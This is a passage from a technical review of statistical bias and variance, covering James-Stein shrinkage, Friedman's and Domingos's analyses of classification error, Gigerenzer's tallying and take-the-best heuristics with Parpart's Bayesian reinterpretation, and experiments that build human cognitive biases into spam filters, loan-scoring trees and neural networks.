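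This method has a lower expected total squared error than the plain averages if there are at least three independent means and the noise is normally distributed with a known and equal size. This holds for any targets and any true values. The figures for ten routes are as follows.

| Total expected squared error, ten routes | Every route saves 2 minutes | Every route saves 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
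| Plain averages | 40 | 40 |
| Halving every average | 20 | 260 |
| James-Stein, towards zero | at most 26 | at most 39 |

Halving wins if the planners happen to be right, but it can lose by any amount. James-Stein gives up some of the possible gain but can't do worse in total than the plain averages.

Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 major league baseball players from the 1970 season. They used each player's batting average (the share of turns at bat that produce a hit) over the first 45 turns to predict his average for the rest of the season. They shrank each average toward the mean of all 18, a version of the method that needs at least four averages. The formula kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from that mean. On the scale they used, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

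One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included as a hard case. Clemente hit .400 over the first 45 turns and .346 over the rest of the season. James-Stein predicted .290, which was further off than the early average. Anyone who followed baseball knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter, but the formula treated all 18 players alike.

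The guarantee covers only the total error across all the means. The expected error for a single mean can be up to about k/4 times that of the plain average, where k is the number of means, or 4.6 times for 18 players. This matters a lot when the means belong to different groups of people. Efron and Morris describe a compromise that limits how far the method may move any one estimate. One setting reduces the worst case from 4.6 to about 1.5 and keeps 80 per cent of the expected savings. It predicted .351 for Clemente, very close to the truth. But it gave a worse prediction for Thurman Munson than the method without the limit, because his early average of .178 was misleading and he hit .316 afterwards.

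The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how good the data are for each case. In a second example, Efron and Morris estimated the rate of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities of El Salvador, relative to the rate expected from the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest observed rate was 29 per cent above expectation, but that figure was very imprecise, and their method reduced it to 3.5 per cent. Another city was 21 per cent above expectation in much more precise data, and its estimate fell only to 19 per cent, which placed it above the first city.

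The James-Stein result strongly supports deliberate bias in general, since it shows that the unbiased estimates are never the best available in these conditions. It gives less support to any particular bias. The guarantee holds for every target, even an absurd one, because the data determine how strongly the estimates shrink toward the target and can reduce the shrinkage to almost nothing when the target is bad. A designer who fixes the strength in advance loses this protection.

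### Measuring bias and variance

To measure bias and variance directly, you have to train the same method many times and know the right answers. Geman and colleagues did this with artificial data, using points in a rectangle crossed by a sine wave and labelling each point as above or below the wave. They made 100 independent training sets of 100 points, trained a model on each, and compared the average of the 100 models with the truth, which they knew because they had designed the task.

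In the version of the task where the labels were always correct, nearest-neighbour prediction worked best with two or three neighbours, and the best neural network had 15 hidden units (the internal elements that determine how complicated a function it can represent). In the other version, labels near the wave were partly random. The best number of neighbours rose to eight or nine, and the best network had a single hidden unit. The wave and the training-set size were the same in both versions, so the noise in the labels made the more biased methods preferable.

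With real data a developer usually has one data set and no access to the truth. An approximate procedure is still possible:

1. Set aside some test cases with recorded outcomes.
2. Draw many training sets of equal size from the remaining data, and train the method on each.
3. For each test case, calculate the variance of the models' predictions around their average. This step does not use the recorded outcomes.
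4. Subtract the variance from the average squared error. The remainder is squared bias plus noise.
5. To separate bias from noise, use cases for which the truth is available, such as simulated ones, or cases with several independent outcomes for the same input.

The last step is often impossible, so researchers make an assumption instead. For handwritten digits, Geman and colleagues treated the recorded label as the truth, which is reasonable because people can read nearly all of the digits. Domingos assumed no noise in any of the 30 data sets, which included medical and credit records. Such an assumption counts all the noise as bias. This does little harm when comparing two versions of a method, since the noise is the same for both, but it exaggerates how much error a more flexible method could remove.

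Simple estimates of bias and variance from resampling are themselves biased, as Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) show in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*. For squared error, this happens because the average of a limited number of models still varies. If V is the variance and there are M independent training sets, the estimate of squared bias is too high by V/M on average. This error is negligible with 100 training sets, but with five it is a fifth of the variance.

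The delivery company has a more serious problem. It could use the bootstrap, drawing new sets of four from its four test days with repeats allowed. The plain average would then show a variance of about 3 instead of 4, because the resampled days differ less from each other than new days would. The halved average would show about 0.75. That figure would be the same whether the route saved 2 minutes or 10, because the spread of the resampled averages doesn't depend on the true saving. Retraining can show that a skew has made a system more stable, but not that it has made the system more accurate.

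An easier check is the learning curve, which plots error on test cases against the amount of training data. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, notes that variance generally falls as the sample grows, so bias can dominate when samples are large. If the test error is still falling steeply and is much higher than the training error, variance is probably the main problem. If both have levelled off at a high value, the cause is bias or noise, and adding more bias is unlikely to help unless it offsets the bias already there. With n test days and a true saving of 2 minutes, the error of the company's plain average is 16/n, which keeps falling as n grows, while the halved average's error is 4/n + 1, which levels off at 1.

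High variance alone does not justify a skew, because more data and averaging several models also reduce it. Domingos tested boosting, which trains a series of models that concentrate on the cases earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. Boosting lowered the error rate of decision trees in 21 of the 30 data sets and raised it in 3. On average, lower variance accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the improvement and lower bias for 0.6. Because boosting made the trees more stable without making them more biased, a designer who proposes a skew should compare it with a similar method as well as with the original system.

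### Predictions that are right or wrong

Many systems make decisions instead of estimating numbers, and their users count the wrong decisions. Bias and variance then no longer simply add up to the error. Suppose the company will adopt the new route only if it saves more than 2 minutes, and the true saving is 3, so it should adopt the route. With four test days, the plain average has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the savings follow a normal distribution, this average falls below 2 and leads to the wrong decision 31 per cent of the time. The halved average has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and leads to the wrong decision 69 per cent of the time. Yet halving lowers the mean squared error, the usual measure of an estimate's accuracy, from 4 to 3.25.

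Suppose the company tests the route for 400 days and still halves the average. The standard deviation falls to 0.1, so the estimate is almost always close to 1.5. This lower variance raises the rate of wrong decisions from 69 to nearly 100 per cent, because chance almost never pushes the estimate over the threshold, as it sometimes did with four test days.

Friedman worked out the general rule for classifiers that estimate a probability and compare it with a threshold, usually one half. For a given case, the error rate depends on which side of the threshold the average estimate falls, and on how many standard deviations away it is. If the average is on the correct side, lower variance reduces the error, and even a large statistical bias does little harm. If it is on the wrong side, lower variance increases the error.

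Friedman varied the number of neighbours in nearest-neighbour prediction on an artificial problem with 20 inputs, only one of which mattered. With 12,800 training cases, averaging 17 neighbours gave the most accurate probabilities, but averaging 7,953 gave the fewest wrong classifications. An average over thousands of neighbours is close to the overall share of each class, so it is a very poor estimate of an individual probability. But the two classes were equally common, so the overall share was one half, exactly the threshold for choosing between them. The estimates stayed on the correct side of that threshold, and the error rate was 1.3 per cent.

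Friedman then made one class three times as common as the other. The same smoothing now pulled estimates towards 75 per cent, past the threshold for many members of the rarer class. The best number of neighbours dropped to 9, and the error rate rose to 10.5 per cent. Subtracting 0.25 from every estimate, so that smoothing pulled them towards the 50 per cent threshold again, cut the error rate to 1.6 per cent. A designer who biases a classifier therefore has to consider where the value it pulls estimates towards lies relative to the decision threshold, as well as how far that value is from the truth.

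Domingos expresses the same effect as a decomposition. The main prediction for a case is the one a method makes most often across training samples. Bias is 0 if the main prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong, and variance is the share of samples that lead to a different prediction. With two classes and no noise, the error rate equals the variance if the main prediction is right and 1 minus the variance if it is wrong. In the company's case with four test days and halving, the main prediction is "do not adopt", the variance is 0.31 and the error rate is 0.69. With more than two classes, variance helps less when the main prediction is wrong, because a different prediction may well be wrong too.

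Friedman and Domingos disagree about how much bias real classifiers can tolerate. Friedman's analysis suggested that very large numbers of neighbours should often work well. Domingos tried between 1 and 21 neighbours on the 30 data sets. On average, going from 1 to 21 raised bias by 4.9 percentage points and lowered variance by only 0.8, and a single neighbour was best in 13 data sets. This is better evidence about ordinary tasks than the artificial problem that Friedman designed to make the effect visible and described as possibly unrepresentative. But 21 neighbours is a small number by Friedman's standards, since the best number in the artificial problem was 57 even with 100 training cases.

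Other researchers have defined bias and variance for classification differently. Kong and Dietterich, for example, define variance as the error left after subtracting bias, so it can be negative. Kohavi and Wolpert avoid negative values, but Domingos objects that under their definition even the best possible classifier can have some bias. A claim that a skew has reduced a classifier's variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used, whereas the classifier's error rate on new cases doesn't depend on that choice.

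## Setting the strength of the assumption: evidence from simple decision rules

The James-Stein method uses the data to set how strongly an assumption affects an estimate. Some psychologists instead defend adopting a strong assumption and keeping it regardless of the data. Much of their evidence comes from tallying and take-the-best, two rules for judging which of two things has more of some quality. Both rules ignore a lot of the available information, yet in some tests they have predicted better than methods that use all of it.

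### How the rules work

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) uses the example of predicting which of two American cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants. The prediction is based on six yes/no facts, called cues. In the table, 1 means the cue points to a higher rate of homelessness.

| Cue, most valid first | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
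| Has rent control | 0 | 0 |
| Vacancy rate below the median | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature above the median | 0 | 1 |
| Unemployment above the median | 1 | 1 |
| Poverty above the median | 1 | 1 |
| Public housing below the median | 1 | 0 |

Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city and gives them all the same weight. Chicago has four and New Orleans has three, so tallying picks Chicago.

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, checks the cues in order of validity and bases its decision on the first one that discriminates between the cities. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it predicts correctly, counting only pairs in which it discriminates. The first cue, rent control, has a validity of 90 per cent, but it doesn't discriminate here because neither city has rent control. The next cue, the vacancy rate, points to Chicago,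 so take-the-best picks Chicago and ignores the other four cues.

Both rules correctly predict a higher rate in Chicago (6,618) than in New Orleans (2,671). They wrongly predict a higher rate in New York than in Chicago, because New York has rent control and leads by five cues to four. New York's rate was 5,024.

The rules can also disagree. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2020) gives the example of a buyer choosing between a rural and an urban home. The most valid cue, closeness to museums, favours the urban home, while price and pollution favour the rural one. Take-the-best picks the urban home, and tallying picks the rural one.

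Tests usually compare simple rules with multiple regression, which gives each cue its own weight and allows for correlations among the cues. If unemployment and poverty usually occur together, for example, regression has to estimate how much each contributes, which is hard to do from a small sample. Tallying only has to learn which way each cue points, which takes very few examples. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, derive a formula for how quickly it can learn this. Suppose a cue is right 80 per cent of the time. After one informative training pair, the chance of having learned the cue's direction correctly is 0.8, so the expected accuracy on a new pair is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. Accuracy rises to 74 per cent after three pairs and 77 per cent after five, close to the maximum of 80.

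### Less-is-more effects

In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights could predict about as well as regression, and sometimes better. Their comparison was slightly unfair, because they tested regression, but not tallying, on new cases. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this with 20 data sets of 11 to 395 objects each, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and mammals' sleep. For every numerical cue, the researchers recorded only whether an object was above or below the median. They fitted each method to half of the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half.

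*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that, on average, regression fitted the training data best but both simple rules predicted new cases better. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per decision, against 7.7 for the other two methods. The reversal was large in one task, predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. According to Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, regression was right for 72 per cent of the training pairs but only 54 per cent of the new ones, while take-the-best fell from 65 to 60 per cent.

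Gigerenzer and Brighton call this a less-is-more effect, meaning that beyond some point more information or computation lowers accuracy, even if it takes no extra effort. They don't claim that less information is always better. The result surprised experts in decision theory, who typically guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

But regression is only one way of using all the cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues also describe a comparison with a Bayesian network, which estimates the important dependencies between cues and took days to compute. Across the 20 data sets, take-the-best came within three percentage points of the network, but the network predicted better.

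The advantage of simple rules over regression is also smaller in a larger collection of data. Şimşek and Buckmann compared the methods on 63 data sets, this time with the original numerical values. Logistic regression was right for 74.7 per cent of new pairs when the methods were trained on half of the objects, compared with 74.3 per cent for take-the-best and 72.5 per cent for tallying. Tallying was generally the most accurate method when there were very few training pairs.

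### A dispute about testing

In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more flexible methods, including a neural network, nearest-neighbour prediction and the decision-tree program C4.5, at predicting which of two German cities had more inhabitants. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the training set contained up to 40 per cent of the cities, but did worse than them with larger training sets.

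Brighton objected in 2006 that Chater's team had scored the methods on all the cities, including those in the training set, which rewards memorising. A program that memorises 80 per cent of the cases and guesses the rest will be right for 90 per cent of the whole set, but only for half of any new cases. A rule that is right for 75 per cent of cases, old or new, scores lower on this test, although it is much more useful. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best beat every rival at every size of training set. Gigerenzer and Brighton report similar results for most of the 20 data sets.

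Take-the-best does not win at every sample size in every task, although Brighton was right about the test. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house-price data, which cover 22 houses (231 pairs), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. Take-the-best beat regression with 20 training pairs and lost to it with 100.

### Variance in simple rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain less-is-more effects using the bias-variance decomposition, which they introduce with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 observations. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, and each further degree allows the curve another bend. The error on the sampled days fell with every added degree, but the error on new observations fell only up to degree 4 and then rose.

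They then invented a town whose true temperature curve had degree 3, so they could calculate bias and variance. Only polynomials of degree 1 and 2 were statistically biased. Yet the degree-2 polynomial predicted better than the degree-10 one, because its lower variance more than made up for its bias.

This is a clear case of a biased model beating an unbiased one, but it gives little support to very strong assumptions, because degree 3 beat both and a middle degree was best in London. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, found the same when they fitted polynomials to New York's 2004 temperatures and forecast those of 2005. The degree-25 curve fitted the 2004 data better than the degree-4 curve, with an average error of 4.3°F against 5.1°F, but degree 4 gave the best forecast. In both cities, only a comparison on new data showed which degree to use.

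Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that differs only in how it orders the cues. After choosing the first cue, the greedy version sets aside the pairs that this cue decides and ranks the other cues by their validity in the remaining pairs. It therefore takes account of dependencies between cues, which take-the-best ignores. They tested both versions in two artificial environments, and each performed better in one of them.

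The greedy version won where the cues were uncorrelated and their validities followed a steeply falling pattern. The digits of a binary number, used to judge which of two numbers is larger, are a simple example:

- The first digit is right whenever it differs between the numbers.
- The second digit is right in 75 per cent of the pairs where it differs. In half of these pairs the first digits are equal and the second digit decides. In the other half the first digit decides, and the second agrees with it only by chance.
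- By the same reasoning, the third digit has a validity of 62.5 per cent and the fourth about 56 per cent.

A small sample can easily put the third and fourth digits in the wrong order. But among pairs with equal first digits, the second digit is always right and the third is right 75 per cent of the time. The greedy version uses these larger differences, so its ordering varies less from sample to sample.

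Take-the-best did better than the greedy version where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible, but some cues discriminated between more pairs than others. "Taller than 150 cm" and "taller than 170 cm" are cues of this kind for comparing people's heights. Neither is ever wrong when it discriminates, so the greedy version gains nothing from ranking the cues again, and each step leaves it fewer pairs from which to learn about the remaining cues.

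Take-the-best had no statistical bias in either environment, and variance explained almost all of the difference between the versions. This makes the subtitle of *Homo Heuristicus*, "Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences", a little misleading. The rule has a strong inductive bias, but in these tests it did not trade statistical bias for lower variance. Ignoring the dependencies reduced variance in one environment and increased it in the other, without changing bias, so a designer can't assume that using less information will make a method more stable.

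### Simple rules as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues object that the simple rules do well because they contain suitable assumptions, and that ignoring information is no advantage in itself. They prove that Bayesian inference becomes tallying when its prior is infinitely strong.

Their starting point is ridge regression, a form of shrinkage for regression weights. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. Ridge regression minimises

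sum of squared errors + θ × sum of squared weights,

where θ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior under which each weight probably lies within a distance of about η from zero. The smaller η is, the stronger the prior and the larger θ.

Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the designer already knows which way each cue points. If all the cues are coded so that a higher value favours an option, no weight can be negative. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

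1. As η shrinks towards zero, the prior allows only tiny weights.
2. Tiny weights hardly affect the predicted outcomes, so the training data are about equally likely under any combination of them. The data therefore barely change the prior.
3. Dividing every weight by η does not change which option has the higher total. After this rescaling, the expected value of every weight approaches the same number, √(2/π), or about 0.8.
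4. With equal weights, the option with more cues in its favour wins, which is tallying.

At the other extreme, when η is very large, the model becomes ordinary regression restricted to weights with the right sign. Strengths in between give models that learn different weights for different cues but keep them closer together than regression does.

For take-the-best they use another model, in which the prior suppresses only the correlations among cues. When the prior is infinitely strong, each cue gets the weight it would have if it were the only cue. If a cue is right in R training pairs and wrong in W, that weight is (R − W)/(R + W), so a cue that is right in three pairs out of four has a weight of 0.5. The model then follows the discriminating cue with the largest weight, as take-the-best does. The link to Bayesian inference is looser here because the designer has to add the instruction to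 follow a single cue, and because the model treats copies of one outcome as separate outcomes, which Parpart and colleagues acknowledge is a misspecification.

### Intermediate strengths

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the same 20 data sets. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 pairs, tested it on the remaining pairs, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. They tried about 20 strengths of the prior, from almost zero to practically infinite. An intermediate strength gave the best predictions in all 20 data sets.

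The second model also reproduced the less-is-more effects. With 10 and 20 training pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 data sets and take-the-best beat it in 18. So the earlier finding holds when the two extremes are compared, but a model between them did better than either.

In the first model, where the designer supplied the direction of every cue, the less-is-more effect disappeared. Regression with the correct directions outperformed tallying even with 10 training pairs. Much of tallying's advantage over ordinary regression therefore seems to come from regression's mistakes about cue directions. A designer who is sure of the directions could build in only those and let the data determine the sizes of the weights. This is harder in practice than in the experiment, where Parpart and colleagues took the directions from the full data sets, including the test pairs.

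They also measured every strength on the test pairs. This shows that a good intermediate strength existed, but not that someone with only 10 or 20 training pairs could have found it. Their theoretical argument has the same limitation. A Bayesian model with the correct prior gives the data exactly the right weight, so extra information can't make its predictions worse on average, but in practice the designer doesn't know the correct prior.

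Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, a team that includes two of the same researchers, use the simple rules as starting points that data can override. They first fit tallying or take-the-best to the training data and write the result as a set of regression weights. For tallying these all have the same size, and for take-the-best each is twice the next. They then run a regression that minimises

sum of squared errors + θ × squared distance from the rule's weights.

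With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and as θ grows the weights approach those of the rule. Standard ridge regression instead shrinks the weights towards zero, which amounts to assuming that no cue matters.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues trained these models on 50 pairs from each of the 20 data sets. Standard ridge regression did well overall, but fell to chance level when the penalty was very strong. The models based on simple rules stayed accurate at every penalty strength, because even the strongest penalty could only turn them into the rule. The model lost this protection when the researchers shuffled the weights from an ordinary regression among the cues and used these as the target, so the content of the prior mattered too.

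The comparison may understate the accuracy of standard ridge regression. Under a very strong penalty, each cue's weight is tiny but still roughly proportional to R − W, and only the relative sizes of the weights matter in a choice between two options. If calculated exactly, ridge regression's accuracy should therefore stay well above chance. Even so, the design has an advantage when the right strength is uncertain, because setting the strength too high still leads to a sensible rule. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found the same robustness when they classified breast tumours from nine cues. In simulated brain scans, where they used a simpler statistical model as the prior, a moderate strength performed better than either extreme.

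### Replies from defenders of simple rules

Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote nine years before Parpart and colleagues, and the objection does not apply to part of their position. They present ridge regression as another example of a biased method that beats an unbiased one, and they say that any rule succeeds only in environments that suit it. Parpart and colleagues agree with both points but dispute Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that minds "would not gain anything" from complex strategies, even if these took no extra time or effort. The claim is true of some strategies, such as regression on a small sample, but the results from the 20 data sets contradict it as a general claim.

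A stronger reply is that an adjustable method needs data for its adjustments. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study of seven investment problems, which compared 14 optimising models with the rule of dividing money equally among the available funds. The models, some of them Bayesian, used ten years of stock data to choose a portfolio for the following month. Equal division used no data, yet it ranked first of the 15 methods on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and no model consistently beat it. A mix of equal division and the optimised portfolio might have done better still, but an investor would have had to estimate the proportions from the same noisy records.

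Critics also argue that take-the-best only looks simple, because someone must first work out how valid every cue is. One critic calculated that this would take 30,627 comparisons for the German cities. Şimşek and Buckmann answer that a few independent comparisons are usually enough to put the cues in a useful order. Parpart and colleagues leave open whether people use the simple rules or something closer to the intermediate models, which would often lead to the same choices.

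### Fixed rules and adjustable priors

A designer with enough data can choose the strength by cross-validation. The candidates should include zero and a strength so high that the model becomes the fixed rule. The winning strength may have suited the held-back cases partly by luck, so the designer also needs a separate test set, used only once, to measure the final error.

When each data point is a pair of objects, the designer should hold out whole objects for testing, because otherwise a city in a test pair may already have appeared in several training pairs. Parpart and colleagues found that holding out whole objects lowered accuracy by a few per cent and that models with weak priors lost the most, so splitting by pair makes the assumption look less useful than it is.

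This procedure needs many cases. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 20 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing this to one point takes about 2,100 comparisons, and the averages for take-the-best and tallying on the 63 data sets were less than two points apart. Testing two strengths on the same cases is more precise, but if their predictions differ in one case in ten, only about two of 20 comparisons will help show which strength is more accurate.

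A fixed rule is therefore defensible when there are too few cases to tune anything and the designer has outside evidence for the directions of the cues and a reason to prefer that rule to others. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, take-the-best suits tasks in which some cues are much more valid than others and the cues overlap, while tallying suits cues of similar validity with little overlap. With hundreds or thousands of independent cases, an adjustable prior is better. Tuning it can still produce the fixed rule if that rule performs best on the held-out cases.

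Between these situations, a designer can use a prior strength that worked on similar tasks. In Parpart and colleagues' tests, the best strength for a data set was roughly the same whether there were 10, 20 or 115 training pairs. This is because the prior describes how large the weights are likely to be, which doesn't depend on the sample size, and Bayesian inference automatically gives a larger sample more influence. A lender with 20 completed loans could start close to tallying, using a strength that had worked for similar lenders, and the weights would move apart as more borrowers repaid or defaulted. If the lender used only tallying, the weights would still be equal after 20,000 loans.

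## Building in human cognitive biases

Tallying and take-the-best are explicit decision rules. Fabi and Hagendorff also want learning algorithms to copy tendencies that psychologists usually count as errors, and a few researchers have built such systems.

### Which reasons carry over to machines

Fabi and Hagendorff note that people have little time and therefore little data, have limited computing power, and cannot copy information directly from one brain to another. GPT-3, by contrast, learned from an amount of text that would take a person 5,000 years of continuous speech to produce. Fabi and Hagendorff argue that scarcity forced people to learn efficiently, and that machines could benefit from the resulting shortcuts.

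The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain such shortcuts by resource rationality, which holds that the best way to think is the one that best balances the quality of a decision against the resources used to reach it. Suppose someone estimates a number by starting from an anchor 64 units too low, and each step of thought halves the remaining gap. The person loses one point for each unit of error and three points for each step. The fourth step is worth taking because it reduces the gap from 8 units to 4, which saves four points, but the fifth would save only two. The person should therefore stop after four steps, with an answer 4 units too low. A computer that loses only a thousandth as many points per step should take 14 steps, which leaves an error of about 0.004 units. Resource rationality therefore justifies far less anchoring in machines than in people.

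*The ABC of heuristics* (2026) also places heuristics within a probabilistic framework. It reanalyses an experiment in which people worked out causes from the timing of events. A model that used only simple counts matched people's judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models. This is evidence about how people think, and a machine that has enough computing power for the full calculation may not need the counts.

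Scarce data is a better reason, because computing power cannot replace missing records, but it doesn't favour human biases over other assumptions.

The advantage of readability also carries over, since regulators increasingly require lenders to justify refusing a loan. This is a reason to replace a neural network with a short rule, but not to add a bias to the network, which would be just as hard to read afterwards. The short rule also doesn't have to come from psychology. Katsikopoulos (2024) notes in *Human and Artificial Decision Making* that heuristics typically use few pieces of information, and that developers optimise some machine-learning models to do the same.

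Fabi and Hagendorff give a further reason for building in human biases, which applies to machines that imitate people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Many people refuse unfair offers, although accepting would leave them better off. A program that trains negotiators should do the same, because its task is to predict what a person would do and copying this tendency makes it more accurate. A program that accepted every offer would be statistically biased.

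*BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano et al., 2022) proposes a research programme on 20 of the roughly 200 cognitive biases that psychologists have named. Most of its research questions concern systems that recognise or exploit a user's biases, such as a recommender that detects when a customer is anchoring. Such a system needs a model of anchoring but doesn't have to anchor its own estimates. The paper's main example of copying biases into the learner itself is a spam filter.

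### Two biases in a spam filter

In *A machine learning model with human cognitive biases*, Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa (2018) built this filter from two tendencies in human inference. Symmetry bias leads people to infer "if the ground is wet, it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet". Mutual exclusivity leads a child who hears "if you don't clean your room, you can't play" to conclude that they can play if they clean it. Neither inference is logically valid, but both biases may help people learn quickly.

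The researchers put these tendencies into naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each word in an email as separate evidence. Let a be the share of spam messages that contain a word, and c the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of spam by a/c for each such word. Taniguchi and colleagues replaced a and c with a formula from a psychological model that correlates closely with human judgements. The formula looks complicated, but its denominator is the same for spam and legitimate mail and therefore cancels. The ratio for each word becomes

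(a + k)/(c + k), where k = (1 − a)(1 − c)/((1 − a) + (1 − c)).

For most words k is a little below one half. Suppose "casino" occurs in 8 of 40 spam messages and 1 of 40 legitimate ones. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of spam by 8, but the modified filter multiplies them by only 1.38. If a word occurs in two spam messages and no legitimate ones, a/c is infinite, while the modified ratio is 1.1. The two human biases move the ratio for every word towards 1, the value for a word that carries no information. The effect is strongest for rare words, whose counts are the least reliable.

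Engineers already do this with additive smoothing, which adds the same number of imaginary occurrences to both counts. Adding one occurrence of "casino" to each gives a ratio of 9/2 = 4.5, and adding about 17.6 gives 1.38, the same ratio as the human biases. Unlike the human biases, this smoothing has less effect as the sample grows. With 240 messages of each kind and the same shares containing "casino", adding one occurrence gives a ratio of 7, close to the observed 8, while the human-bias ratio stays at 1.38.

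Taniguchi and colleagues tested the filter on two public collections of email, one with 5,797 messages and the other with 2,893. Their balanced training samples ranged from 40 spam and 40 legitimate messages to 240 of each, and they also tried unbalanced samples. They compared the filter with plain naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, random forests and a small neural network. With balanced or moderately unbalanced samples, the modified filter was more accurate than plain naive Bayes.

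This shows that the change helped, but the comparison did not include naive Bayes with tuned smoothing, so it can't show that the human origin of the change mattered. The filter was probably steady on unbalanced samples because the researchers set all the naive Bayes models to treat spam and legitimate mail as equally likely beforehand. The plain version, which lacked the change, was steady too. Support vector machines and random forests, by contrast, increasingly mistook spam for legitimate mail as the share of spam in the training data fell.

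The human biases also failed in one of the hardest tests. When the sample contained only 25 spam messages and the researchers kept adding legitimate ones, the modified filter caught less and less spam, while plain naive Bayes did not decline this way. The best model overall also used the frequency of each word relative to all the words in its class. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that this addition does not come from human cognition, and conclude that human biases alone may not be powerful enough.

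Manome and colleagues added the same two biases to a classifier that compares new cases with stored examples. In *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases*, they report that both biased versions outperformed the unbiased one. The biased versions did better on data such as measurements of iris flowers but poorly on sonar signals. The researchers speculate that human biases suit data that people can understand. They also mention that the unbiased version updates one label after each example, whereas the biased versions update several and so reduce their learning rates sooner. Testing an unbiased version with a faster schedule could show whether the gains come from the biases themselves or from the learning rates.

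### Simple trees and neural networks for loans

Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, worked with 4,445 short-term loans in the United Kingdom, of which borrowers repaid 71 per cent. They started from a fast-and-frugal tree, a heuristic that asks a few questions in a fixed order and can reach a decision after each one. Its first question was whether the applicant had been in the same job for at least five years. In one test sample, 354 of the 404 applicants who met this condition repaid.

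They then trained ten neural networks on the tree's five variables and plotted how the predicted risk depended on each variable and on pairs of them. The plots suggested that home ownership mattered more than having a fixed job, so they swapped the two questions. In another version they also added two conditions, one of which was that a fixed job counted in an applicant's favour only if the applicant had savings. The table gives averages over 100 random divisions of the data.

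| Model | All decisions correct | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 72.6% | 76.1% | 63.5% |
| Tree with two questions swapped | 76.6% | 92.4% | 36.4% |
| Tree with swap and added conditions | 76.6% | 90.2% | 41.9% |
| Neural networks, all 13 variables | 78.8% | 89.4% | 52.5% |
| Logistic regression, all 13 variables | 79.1% | 91.5% | 47.0% |

The changes raised overall accuracy by four percentage points, but a lender who approved everyone would be right 71 per cent of the time. Among 100 typical applicants, the original tree approves about 11 who will default and refuses 17 who would repay. The tree with added conditions approves 17 defaulters and refuses 7 good borrowers. Gadzinski and Castello had chosen the original tree to maximise the average of the last two columns, which is 69.8 per cent for that tree and 66.1 per cent for the one with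 added conditions. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much a default costs the lender.

Fabi and Hagendorff cite an earlier paper by Gadzinski and Castello, *Fast and Frugal heuristics augmented*, as one of only two explicit attempts to build cognitive biases into machine learning. But in their 2022 experiment, Gadzinski and Castello instead used neural networks to find what the heuristic had left out, and then made the heuristic more complicated. Restricting the networks to the heuristic's five variables lowered their accuracy from 78.8 to 77.1 per cent, although the difference could be chance. The experiment supports short trees as a readable alternative that is a few points less accurate, but it gives no evidence that a human bias makes a network predict better.

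### Distilling a chosen prior

A designer can also specify an inductive bias mathematically and train a network to have it. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023; journal version 2025) does this for language, using a Bayesian prior that favors artificial languages with short definitions. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB".

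The procedure, called inductive bias distillation, repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a language at random from the prior, and draw some training strings and test strings from it.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

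This process produces starting weights from which the network learns such languages quickly. McCoy and Griffiths tested the distilled network on 56 languages excluded from the process. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, whereas the distilled network came close to the Bayesian learner. The distilled network also took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

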